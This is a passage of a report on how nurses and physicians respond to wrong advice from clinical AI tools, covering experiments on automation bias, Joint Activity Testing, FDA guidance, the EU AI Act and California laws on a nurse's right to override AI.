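A wrong answer could also affect treatment, because the app based its care advice on the wound characteristics the nurse had recorded. A nurse who confirmed the wrong wound type would get advice for that type. Some nurses avoided this risk by accident because they filled in the app only after finishing the dressing.

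The nurses were volunteers and knew that someone was watching, which probably made them more careful than usual. The two groups also worked at different times. Of the 88 sessions, 71 took place in intensive care, so the app may have had a different effect on a busy general ward.

### A sepsis alert and a nurse who refused

In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, describes being asked to act on an alert he thought was dangerous. An elderly woman arrived in the emergency department with very low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis. The charge nurse told Hart to take her to a room, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

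When Hart examined her, he found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital said it could not comment on a specific case and that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement.

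The alert may have been right. Low blood pressure is a common sign of sepsis, and the article does not report whether the woman had sepsis. The danger came from a protocol that required fluid for a possible diagnosis without allowing for her kidneys. A study that checked only the tool's diagnosis might count this case as a success.

The charge nurse had not found the catheter but had the authority to give the order. Hart had to argue with this more senior colleague while a sick patient waited. Participants in the experiments on wounds and written diagnoses faced no such conflict, because each decided alone and nobody told them to comply. Even if hospital rules let nurses override an alert, they may find it easier to give the fluid.

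The way hospitals measure performance can add to this pressure. The COMPOSER evaluation found that staff completed the recommended set of sepsis treatments 5 percentage points more often once the alert was in use. It counted this as an improvement, and for most patients with sepsis it probably was. But under a simple tally of protocol compliance, Hart's refusal would count as a failure.

His account shows that an alert can push staff towards a harmful action, but one incident cannot show how often this happens. A nurse who had given the fluid might have blamed the patient's later breathing trouble on the illness and never connected it with the alert. Nurses who reject a correct alert also have little reason to tell a reporter about it.

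### Alarms that nurses must check

In 2023, UC Davis Health in California began using the BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing, in its bone marrow transplant unit. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, told Scientific American that its notifications were vague and that she often responded to alarms and found no problem. Hospital leaders had said the device could help detect bleeding in the brain, a particular risk for these patients. Beebe objected that slurred speech or difficulty waking would appear first, and that the BioButton measured neither.

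UC Davis Health dropped the device after about a year. According to Beebe, the hospital found that nurses noticed much sooner than the device did when patients were really sick. The hospital said only that the alerts offered no clear advantage over its existing monitors. Beebe was not a neutral observer, since she represents the nurses' union at UC Davis and had asked for talks with the hospital before the rollout, but by both accounts the device added little. The hospital ran it alongside its existing monitors, which let it compare the two before anyone had to depend on the new one.

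Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, estimates that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false alarms, though this is an impression rather than a count. If he is right, the system has a lower rate of false alarms than NEWS2, where about seven in eight warnings were false. He complains that hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk.

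The policy requires nurses to check every alert, which makes them less likely to dismiss a correct one, but the checks take time from other patients. If a nurse gets six alerts in a shift, each check takes ten minutes and half the alerts are false, she spends half an hour on false alerts. Vignette experiments don't capture this effect because checking one case never delays another. Kaiser Permanente replied that its tools support clinicians, that care teams make the decisions, and that it rigorously tests and continuously monitors the systems.

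Epic, which makes a widely used sepsis model, also disputes criticism of its product. Outside evaluations found the model substantially less accurate than Epic's marketing had suggested. Epic says that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes with the model and that a second version performs better. Both findings can be true, because a model that misses many cases can still improve care if its correct alerts lead to earlier treatment and nurses keep looking for the patients it misses.

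Checking an AI system's work also takes time when the system does a task that nurses used to do. At Mount Sinai in New York, an AI agent called Sofiya phones patients before heart procedures. The unit's director said it had saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months. Denash Forbes, a nurse at the hospital, told the city council that nurses still have to check Sofiya's work. The 200 hours is a net saving only if someone subtracted the time spent checking. In their review, El Arab and colleagues found no evidence that such systems reduce nurses' workload once the whole task is counted.

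### What nurses report about overreliance

For *Nurses’ Experiences With Artificial Intelligence*, Alanazi, Tawfik and colleagues (2026) surveyed 210 intensive care nurses in six hospitals in one Egyptian governorate and interviewed 14 nurses. The interviewees thought AI tools could help with alerts, reviewing information and communication, but they worried about trusting the tools too much.

The questionnaire asked about decision-making style and missed care, not about errors made with AI. About 81% of the nurses had received some training or support in using AI tools, and those without it did not report clearly more or less missed care. The nurses reported their own AI use, and the researchers had no records from the software. The results are a poor guide to nurses elsewhere because the nurses were young, with an average age of 26, and the researchers recruited whoever was conveniently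 available.

*Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, an interview study in China, reports a more favourable view. Nurses who had used AI triage said that it reduced differences caused by experience and fatigue. One liked that the system would classify patients by the same standards whoever used it and whenever they did. This consistency is valuable when the standards suit the patient, but when they don't, every nurse who accepts the recommendation will make the same mistake, and a more experienced colleague on the next shift may see the same wrong triage level on the screen.

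Self-reports are also least useful for the errors that matter most here, because a nurse cannot report being misled by a tool if she never noticed it. What she can report is limited to things she is aware of, such as a worry about overreliance or an alert she remembers rejecting.

### Why patient records seldom reveal wrong advice

Those unnoticed mistakes can be hard to find in patient records because treatment can hide whether an alert was right. Suppose a tool raises 100 alerts and staff respond to all of them. Twenty patients go to intensive care and 80 recover on the ward. A reviewer might count 80 false alarms, but if prompt treatment kept 15 of those 80 patients out of intensive care, their alerts were correct and only 65 were false. The reviewer could not identify those 15 patients from the records alone.

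Patients the tool missed are easier to find. If it showed a low risk for someone who had a cardiac arrest an hour later, the prediction was probably wrong. But the records do not show whether the low figure reassured the nurse or whether the nurse also saw no warning signs.

Separating the two requires a comparison with similar patients for whom the tool made a prediction that nobody saw. The trial in children's emergency departments had such patients, because the sepsis software ran silently before staff could see its alerts. Among children whose septic shock the software missed, researchers could compare how quickly staff treated them before and after the alerts became visible. Slower treatment afterward would suggest that staff took the absence of an alert as reassurance. But with only 1,331 visits, the trial probably included too few missed cases to give a clear answer.

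## Interface and training measures that have been tested

Researchers have tested several measures, mostly on physicians and medical students. Some change what a tool displays or when, and others train the people who use it. A useful measure would lead clinicians to reject more wrong advice without rejecting much more correct advice or spending too long on each decision. Only two measures have involved large numbers of nursing students. The Ohio State annotations made no significant difference when shown beside a prediction, and a course on finding AI errors has no results yet.

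### Information without a recommendation

Clinicians cannot accept a wrong recommendation from a tool that only organises a patient's data. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* tested whether such a tool helps people who must decide quickly. The 35 participants, 34 physicians and one nurse practitioner, came from six US health systems. They watched 12 videos based on real cases of injured children and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or a neurosurgical procedure. The researchers chose cases in which one of the two decisions was a close call.

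In each video, a voice reported the ambulance crew's findings and then the hospital examination. The report took about 90 seconds, and participants had another 30 seconds to finish. Three cases had no AI display. In three others, a screen collected the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted abnormal and worsening signs. In the remaining six, the same screen added a risk estimate and a recommendation for each decision after the report ended. Three of these 12 recommendations were wrong. The researchers told participants that the system could occasionally make mistakes.

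| | No AI | Information | Information and recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, when participants settled on an answer during the report | 56% | 55% | 64% |
| Correct, when they settled on an answer after the report | 55% | 65% | 68% |
| Odds ratio for a correct decision, compared with no AI (95% interval) | – | 1.26 (0.79 to 1.98) | 1.80 (1.21 to 2.70) |

Displaying information with recommendations improved decisions, but displaying information alone did not clearly improve them. The direct comparison of the two displays was inconclusive, and neither measurably changed how long participants took.

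The first row of the table shows a gap between 55% and 64%, even though the two AI displays were identical until the report ended. Some of the gap arises because answers that participants corrected after seeing a recommendation no longer count as early answers, but they made only 16 such corrections in 408 decisions. The rest may be due to chance or easier cases, so the odds ratio of 1.80 probably overstates the effect of the recommendations.

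In a third of decisions, participants had moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared. When they did see it, they rarely changed their answers, so they avoided most of the harm from wrong recommendations but also missed most of the benefit of right ones. They switched from a right answer after a wrong recommendation in 2 of 31 decisions (6%) and kept a wrong answer after a right recommendation in 51 of 66 (77%).

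Participants answered anonymously and faced no consequences for ignoring the system. Several worried that in practice, going against a recommendation could cause distrust in the team or legal trouble. One surgical resident expected to be more afraid of contradicting the AI in a real emergency, and a registered nurse with less authority might be even more afraid.

The researchers put errors only in the recommendations, so the experiment does not show what happens when the information itself is misleading, as annotations without a prediction sometimes were in the Ohio State experiment.

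### Warnings that the tool can be wrong

A general warning is easy to add to any tool. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested such a warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. The researchers wrote three cases that each fit two diagnoses, and the students chose one diagnosis for each case. The students then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis, and they could change their answer. One randomly chosen group also saw a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information.

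Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it. The odds ratio was 1.09 (95% CI 0.46 to 2.59), which is compatible with the notice lowering the rate from 15.3% to about 8% or raising it to about 32%. The title's claim that warnings "fail" is therefore too strong, although the trial gives no reason to expect much from them.

The students were also not very receptive to the advice, and Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT already had so little credibility with them that a warning could hardly reduce it. The students had committed to an answer before seeing the advice, and the feedback disagreed with them every time, which may have made them suspicious. A nurse who sees advice before forming an opinion might respond differently.

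Because both diagnoses fitted each case, the trial cannot show whether the notice would make people reject good advice. The notice could have that effect, since its wording is the same whether the advice is right or wrong. If it appeared beside every sepsis score, it would not help a nurse tell which scores to doubt.

### Recording a judgement before seeing the advice

Nurses who record their own judgement before seeing AI advice have something to compare it with. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied whether recording a judgement first changes final decisions in clinical imaging. Research summarised in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* found that asking for a provisional decision can reduce acceptance of both right and wrong AI advice, and that users find such systems less useful.

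Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, describe in detail the skin-disease experiment that Columbia DBMI described. In one part, 153 practising primary care physicians each diagnosed 12 photographs. Some gave a diagnosis before they saw the AI's suggestion. The others saw the suggestion first, answered, and then reconsidered with the suggestion hidden. The two groups' final accuracy differed by an estimated 2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

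The order did seem to affect how much physicians deferred to the AI. Xu and colleagues call participants deferential if they were right only on cases where the AI was right. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's advice came first. But each of the eight combinations of order and explanation had only about 19 physicians, so this difference amounts to three or four people.

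The label also fits some physicians who did not defer. Without AI, they named the right disease first only 11.5% of the time. A physician with that success rate would get both of two cases wrong 78% of the time. If the AI was wrong on the same two cases, the physician would count as deferential even after ignoring it. These physicians' accuracy also had little room to fall, which may explain why wrong advice barely reduced it.

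Everett and colleagues found that overall scores were similar whether or not physicians saw the AI's opinion first, but those who did scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% interval 1.1 to 16). The AI's advice was mostly good, so following it more closely would tend to raise physicians' scores. Showing the AI's opinion first might lower scores if the tool were less accurate.

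Seeing the AI's opinion first may also save time. Physicians spent an average of 631 seconds per case when they saw it first and 688 when they answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. An extra minute and a half each time would matter to a nurse who has to record a judgement for every patient on every round.

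Having people answer before they see an AI's advice does not prevent wrong advice from doing harm. In the radiography experiment *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, students answered before they saw the AI's feedback. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.0 percentage points, but wrong feedback lowered it. In contrast, the expert dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues, who also answered first, rejected most of the advice that would have corrected them.

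None of these experiments compared the two orders among nurses. The palliative care experiment by Bruun and colleagues included nurses, but everyone in it answered first.

This approach would suit some ward tools better than others. A nurse can grade the red patch on the woman's heel before an app does. A deterioration alert, however, is meant to draw attention to a patient whom nobody may be assessing, so hiding it until someone has examined her would defeat its purpose. A hospital could instead message the nurse to check the woman, and reveal the risk score only after the nurse has recorded a level of concern. That would keep a misleading score from influencing the nurse's first impression, but it wouldn't help patients the tool fails to flag, because the nurse would get no message.

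### Showing how reliable each recommendation is

A warning would be more useful if it varied from patient to patient. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial of 72 physicians who had all received AI training. Each worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

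The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, which was meant to set realistic expectations. For each case, this group also saw a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour. The researchers calculated the ratings by averaging results from three language models of different families.

Physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This evidence is stronger than the evidence for a general warning, though the true benefit could be small. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so it cannot show which helped. The overall score also combines cases with right and wrong recommendations, so a large gain on the wrong ones could hide a smaller loss on right ones that received a poor rating.

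The ratings may have looked more useful than they would be in practice. The researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's output, so other models had a good chance of detecting them. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake about an unusual patient, other models may make the same mistake and rate the advice highly, which would give the physician an extra reason to accept it.

Even a fairly good rating system would flag a lot of correct advice, because most advice from a good tool is correct. Suppose a tool is right for 90 of 100 patients, and the light turns red for half of its mistakes and a tenth of its correct recommendations. Clinicians would see 14 red lights, nine of them on correct advice, and five wrong recommendations would get a green light. If checking each red light takes five minutes, clinicians would spend 70 minutes to catch at most five errors.

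Experiments outside medicine have had mixed results. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment in which people managed uncrewed vehicles with automated advice. Telling them how confident the automation was did not help them use it more accurately, decide faster or reduce their workload.

In some earlier experiments, however, alarms that indicated how likely a problem was worked better than on-off alarms. Participants were also doing a second task, so they may have felt they had less time to check the advice and relied more on the stated likelihood. Ward nurses also have to handle several tasks at once, so a graded alert might help them more than it helps someone studying a single case without interruption. It could also mislead them more when the grade is wrong. Qazi and colleagues tested only physicians, so a trial with nurses would need to measure both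 effects.

### AI training for physicians

Hospitals could also teach clinicians how AI systems fail and how to check their output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

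The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary reference sources. Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
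|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors affected only those three, the reasoning score on them fell by about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so this figure combines the harm from the errors with the loss of help from correct advice.

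The course did not make physicians immune to wrong advice, since they still lost 14 points overall. The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost more points or the same number. They might even have lost fewer, if the course encouraged physicians to consult ChatGPT more often.

The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gives its aim as measuring automation bias when physicians use ChatGPT, so this limitation is not a flaw in the trial. It does mean that the result is not evidence that training is useless. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial with 60 physicians in Pakistan, has the same limitation because all 60 had completed AI training.

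To measure a course's effect, researchers would have to assign it at random and then give some people in each group sound advice and others partly wrong advice. Suppose untrained physicians scored 85% with sound advice and 65% with partly wrong advice, while trained physicians scored 82% and 73%. The course would have raised scores by 8 points when the advice was partly wrong and lowered them by 3 points when it was sound. Whether the course is worthwhile would depend on how often the tool is wrong.

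Courses also take staff away from patients. Giving 20 hours of training to each of the 40 nurses on a ward would take 800 working hours, so a hospital would want to know that the training works.

### Teaching nursing students to find errors

A trial at Chengdu Medical College in China randomly assigns whole classes of undergraduate nursing students either to practise criticising AI answers or to study the same cases without AI, according to its protocol, *Effect of AI Critical Appraisal Training on Critical Thinking in Nursing Students* (2026). The trial listing from Syfrah (2026) gives a target of 400 students and an expected completion date of April 2027.

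Students in the AI group complete four surgical nursing cases over eight weeks. For each case, they question an AI tool, save the whole conversation and mark at least three errors or debatable points in its answers. They then correct these points with evidence from textbooks and write a short reflection. Students in the other group use textbooks and other non-AI resources, and declare that they have not used AI.

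This exercise is closer to what a nurse needs than a lecture on how language models work, because students practise checking specific advice against a reliable source. However, the rule about three errors requires students to find fault even when the AI's answer is sound, so they may learn to distrust good advice. Allowing "debatable points" softens the rule. A safer exercise would mix sound and flawed answers and give students credit for accepting the sound ones.

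The trial's main outcome is a 70-item questionnaire on which students rate their own disposition to think critically. The researchers will also measure AI literacy and clinical reasoning, and score a written case analysis. None of the listed outcomes measures how often students accept wrong recommendations or reject right ones. Students could rate themselves higher on critical thinking after the course and still follow a misleading sepsis score on the ward. The comparison group does not use AI, so any difference between the groups could come simply from using AI rather than from looking for its errors.

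Medical schools are trying similar exercises. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do and then used a web application with a built-in chatbot.

Broader research on AI in nursing education does not answer the question either. *Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice Education*, a meta-analysis, found that teaching with AI improved critical thinking by 0.43 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 67th percentile of a comparison group. But students can learn to reason better with a mostly accurate AI tutor without learning to notice its errors. The meta-analysis links safer practice to focused training in assessing AI output.

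## Testing a tool together with the nurses who will use it

No display or training course has yet reliably stopped clinicians from following wrong advice, so a hospital choosing a tool needs to know how its own nurses will respond when the tool is wrong. Joint Activity Testing, the method used in the Ohio State patient-monitoring experiment, is one way to find out.

### From easy cases to hard ones

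In *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, Morey and Rayo describe a method for measuring how well people and a machine perform together as their task gets harder. Their laboratory has used it in health care and intelligence analysis.

Testers choose cases that range from easy to hard for the algorithm. People then judge the cases with and without the tool. The testers plot performance against difficulty, with one line for people alone and another for people with the tool. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* calls this plot a joint performance graph. If performance collapses on the hard cases, the combination of person and machine is brittle.

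Suppose a hospital tests a deterioration tool on five past patients, all of whom turned out to need a physician urgently. The lower the risk the tool shows, the worse it has done. (A full test would also include stable patients, to count needless calls.)

| Patient | Risk shown by the tool | Nurses who call, without the tool | Nurses who call, with the tool | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
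| A | 90% | 70% | 90% | +20 |
| B | 75% | 65% | 85% | +20 |
| C | 60% | 65% | 80% | +15 |
| D | 40% | 70% | 75% | +5 |
| E | 5% | 90% | 50% | −40 |
| Average | | 72% | 76% | +4 |

The tool improves nurses' decisions on average but makes them much worse for patient E. On their own, 10% of nurses miss this emergency, but 50% miss it when they see the tool's reassuring figure.

On a graph, the line for nurses with the tool would start above the other line and fall below it between patients D and E. If both lines are straight between those points, they cross at a displayed risk of about 36%. The hospital could then search its records to see how often the tool would have shown a risk below that level for a patient who was about to deteriorate.

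Morey and Rayo designed the method to help testers anticipate situations they have not tested. Predictions based on so few patients are uncertain. Two patients may look very different even if the tool displays a 5% risk for both, and a nurse is more likely to ignore that figure if the patient is visibly struggling to breathe.

### Requirements for an evaluation

In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) propose that evaluators should, at minimum, measure people and AI together and include challenging cases on which the AI does well, moderately and badly. In the example, testing the algorithm alone would show that it was wrong about patient E, but not that it would change so many nurses' minds. Leaving out patient E would make the tool look beneficial for everyone.

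In AI Frontiers, the same researchers warn against relying on patches. A developer who learned about patient E might retrain the algorithm on similar patients, but the new version could fail on others. No test covers every situation, so they want evaluations to help professionals recognise and recover from unexpected failures. The Ohio State experiment did not measure recovery. To do that, a test would have to show nurses how each patient changes over several hours and record when they notice that the tool is wrong.

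So far, few studies have tested nurses working with agentic AI systems, which can carry out several steps on their own. El Arab and colleagues found only two reports that evaluated such systems in live nursing workflows.

### Costs and the choice of bad cases

Joint tests are slower and more expensive than automated tests of an algorithm, and AI Frontiers acknowledges that they require considerable planning and expertise. A test in which 60 nurses each spent two hours would take 120 hours of nursing time, and testing four versions of the software in a year would take 480. A hospital could save time by first running each new version on the cases from the earlier test and bringing nurses back only if the predictions had changed. However, this would miss changes that affected only kinds of patients not included in those cases.

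The Ohio State researchers are developing software and a step-by-step guide so that people without extensive statistical training can analyse the results. They want developers to run joint tests early, before changing a tool becomes too expensive.

The choice of which mistakes to test can determine the result. A vendor could pick mistakes that would mislead few nurses, while a critic could search thousands of records for the few that would mislead almost everyone. Some of the algorithm's worst mistakes may also involve patients whose deterioration nobody could have predicted from the available data.

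Testers could choose cases more fairly by running the tool on a year's past patients and sorting its predictions by how wrong they were. They could then draw cases at random from the best, middle and worst tenths. They would have to set this selection rule before seeing how nurses responded. Clinicians who had not seen the predictions could also rate how recognisable each patient's condition was, which would help testers tell whether nurses' mistakes came from a misleading prediction or a condition that was hard to recognise.

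AI Frontiers reports that every Joint Activity Test so far has revealed significant vulnerabilities. This is expected when testers deliberately look for cases where the algorithm fails, and a hospital can't decide whether to reject a tool from this result alone. It also has to decide how much harm it would accept in rare cases in return for benefits in common ones.

### The average effect on patients

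The five patients count equally in the test, but patients like E may be rare on a real ward. The average effect therefore depends on how common they are:

Average effect = (share like A to D × average gain) − (share like E × loss)

Suppose that 2% of deteriorating patients resemble E and the rest are evenly divided among the other four types, for whom the average gain is 15 percentage points:

Average effect = (0.98 × 15) − (0.02 × 40) = 13.9 percentage points

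For every 1,000 deteriorating patients, nurses using the tool would make about 147 more calls for patients like A to D and eight fewer for patients like E. Rejecting the tool because of patient E would lose a net total of about 139 calls. The tool would reduce the total number of calls only if more than about 27% of deteriorating patients resembled E.

In the CONCERN trial, deaths fell even though nobody had separately analysed the effect of wrong scores, which is a strong argument for judging tools by their average effect. AI Frontiers argues that average gains can hide rare but catastrophic failures, and that thorough testing before deployment is essential when failure matters. But if a tool saves lives, delaying it also means that some patients die who could have been saved.

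Even a hospital that cares only about the average effect has good reason to look for the worst cases. Suppose patients like E take beta blockers, which can keep the heart rate from rising as a patient gets sicker. The hospital could hide the risk figure for patients on these drugs. If nurses did not find the missing figure reassuring, the hospital would keep the 147 extra calls and avoid losing the eight. A trial that reported only the average effect would not show which patients to exclude.

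A joint test with a few dozen nurses is also much smaller than the CONCERN trial, which covered about 61,000 hospital stays. It makes sense to run the joint test first and use the results to improve the tool, although only a trial can show whether patients do better.

### Showing how a tool may be wrong

The Ohio State group's design principle for these tools is also that a machine should show people how it may be misaligned with the world. A related paper, *Towards Joint Activity Design Heuristics* (Morey, Walli and colleagues, 2023), gives a preliminary list of ten requirements for machines that work with people, intended as a step towards practical guidance for designers.

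For the woman with pneumonia, a screen showing an 8% risk of sepsis might also show that her breathing rate was last measured six hours ago and that nobody has recorded her alertness since the morning. The nurse would then know what to check before trusting the figure. The annotations in the Ohio State experiment highlighted relevant data rather than data that were missing or out of date.

A tool can warn only about problems it can detect, so a loose sensor that produces plausible but false readings might trigger no warning. Nurses may also start to ignore the warnings if nearly every patient has some missing data.

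### What the FDA expects of decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a similar approach in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its guidance on which decision support it regulates as a medical device. The guidance recommends that software alert clinicians to missing, corrupted or unexpected data. It is not binding, and developers may meet the underlying law in other ways. This version, dated 29 January, replaced one published about three weeks earlier.

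Software must meet four legal criteria to fall outside the definition of a device. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as continuous sensor readings. It must work with medical information. It must support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement. Finally, it must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. For this last criterion, the FDA recommends providing plain-language information about the software's inputs, methods and test results.

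The FDA is concerned with independent review partly because of automation bias, which it notes can cause both commission and omission errors. The risk increases when there is too little time to consider other information, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the independent-review criterion. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

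Under these criteria, an app that grades the woman's heel ulcer from a photograph is a device. A tool that predicts sepsis within twelve hours probably is too, because the FDA's examples of devices include software that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours. But the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules on software that suggests a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. This applies only if one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

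This approach has a weakness, because a clinician may be able to review the basis for a recommendation and still miss the mistake, as happened in the Ohio State experiment. The FDA notes that developers may sometimes need usability testing to show that their software allows independent review. In this guidance, the FDA does not ask them to measure how often users accept wrong advice, or cover the tests that software must pass if it is a device.

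### Human oversight in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias and stop the system. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output.

AI Frontiers criticises Article 14 for requiring human oversight without examining how AI shapes people's decisions. The criticism is partly fair, because Article 14 addresses automation bias but does not require developers to measure how people perform when the output is wrong. Awareness of this bias may also offer little protection, since a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no clear effect on medical students.

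The requirements do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* includes medical devices in the later group. The Act lists emergency patient triage among the stand-alone uses, so the rules could apply from the earlier date to a triage tool that is not a medical device.

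### A nurse's right to override AI

California's AB 1979 goes further than the FDA's guidance by placing a duty on hospitals. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026). The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) lists the California Nurses Association as the bill's sponsor.

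The law requires health facilities and clinics to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when AI informs care. It also bars them from using AI to independently perform clinical work that legally requires a licence, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026).

The wording matters because a nurse who is able to reject an alert may still follow it without thinking. Hospitals had objected to an earlier version of the bill that required them to ensure that professionals exercised independent judgement. The California Hospital Association's *AB 1979 Oppose Unless Amended Assembly Floor Alert* argued that only the individual practitioner can do that. The objection is fair, but a hospital can still influence nurses' judgement through staffing, protocols and the way it displays advice. The law does not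 specify which steps are reasonable, or require a hospital to test whether its nurses catch the tool's mistakes.

Another new California law, SB 503, requires developers to give hospitals information about a tool's performance and requires hospitals to monitor its effects. The law concerns unequal effects by characteristics such as race, sex and age, so a hospital could comply without measuring whether nurses rely on the tool too much.

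AB 1979 does not expressly protect nurses from retaliation for overriding a tool. A separate bill, AB 2575, would have done so. Assemblymember Liz Ortega, who wrote the bill, said in Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575 Rage Against the Machine* that health workers could face blame for following a wrong output and retaliation for overriding it. GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) gives the text that legislators passed, which would have barred employers from punishing workers solely for overriding or relying on a decision-support system while using their professional judgement. It would also have barred developers and hospitals from arguing that they were not liable for harm because a clinician failed to override the output.

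Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on the day he signed AB 1979. Holland & Knight report that he considered the "solely based on" standard impractical and thought the state's labor commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical care. The California Hospital Association opposed the bill in *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), arguing that providers use AI only to assist with care, not to make care decisions.

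The case of Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse who refused to give the fluid that a sepsis protocol required, shows why such a law could be hard to apply. AB 2575 preserved workers' duty to follow written policies, except those that required them to defer to a tool's output. In a similar dispute under that bill, California officials might have had to decide whether the sepsis protocol was one of those exceptions.

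Senators Markey and Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Congress' *Right to Override Act* (2025) in October, but it has not become law. According to a summary by Modern Action, the bill would require written policies that let workers quickly override AI advice, along with training on the tools and their limits. Each organisation would also need an AI committee in which at least half the members are not managers. The president of National Nurses United, a nurses' union, endorsed the bill in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

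In its February 2026 position statement, *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, the American Academy of Nursing asks for human oversight standards in all AI policies and for clear ways to escalate disagreements between a nurse's judgement and AI advice. It does not explicitly call for a right to override. An escalation route could help a nurse in Hart's position sooner than a right to complain about retaliation afterwards, provided that someone with authority responds.

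The Academy also wants hospitals to assess how AI will affect nurses' work before deploying it, and to include nurse scientists and informatics specialists in purchasing decisions. A hospital could include a joint test in that assessment, although the Academy does not specifically ask for one.
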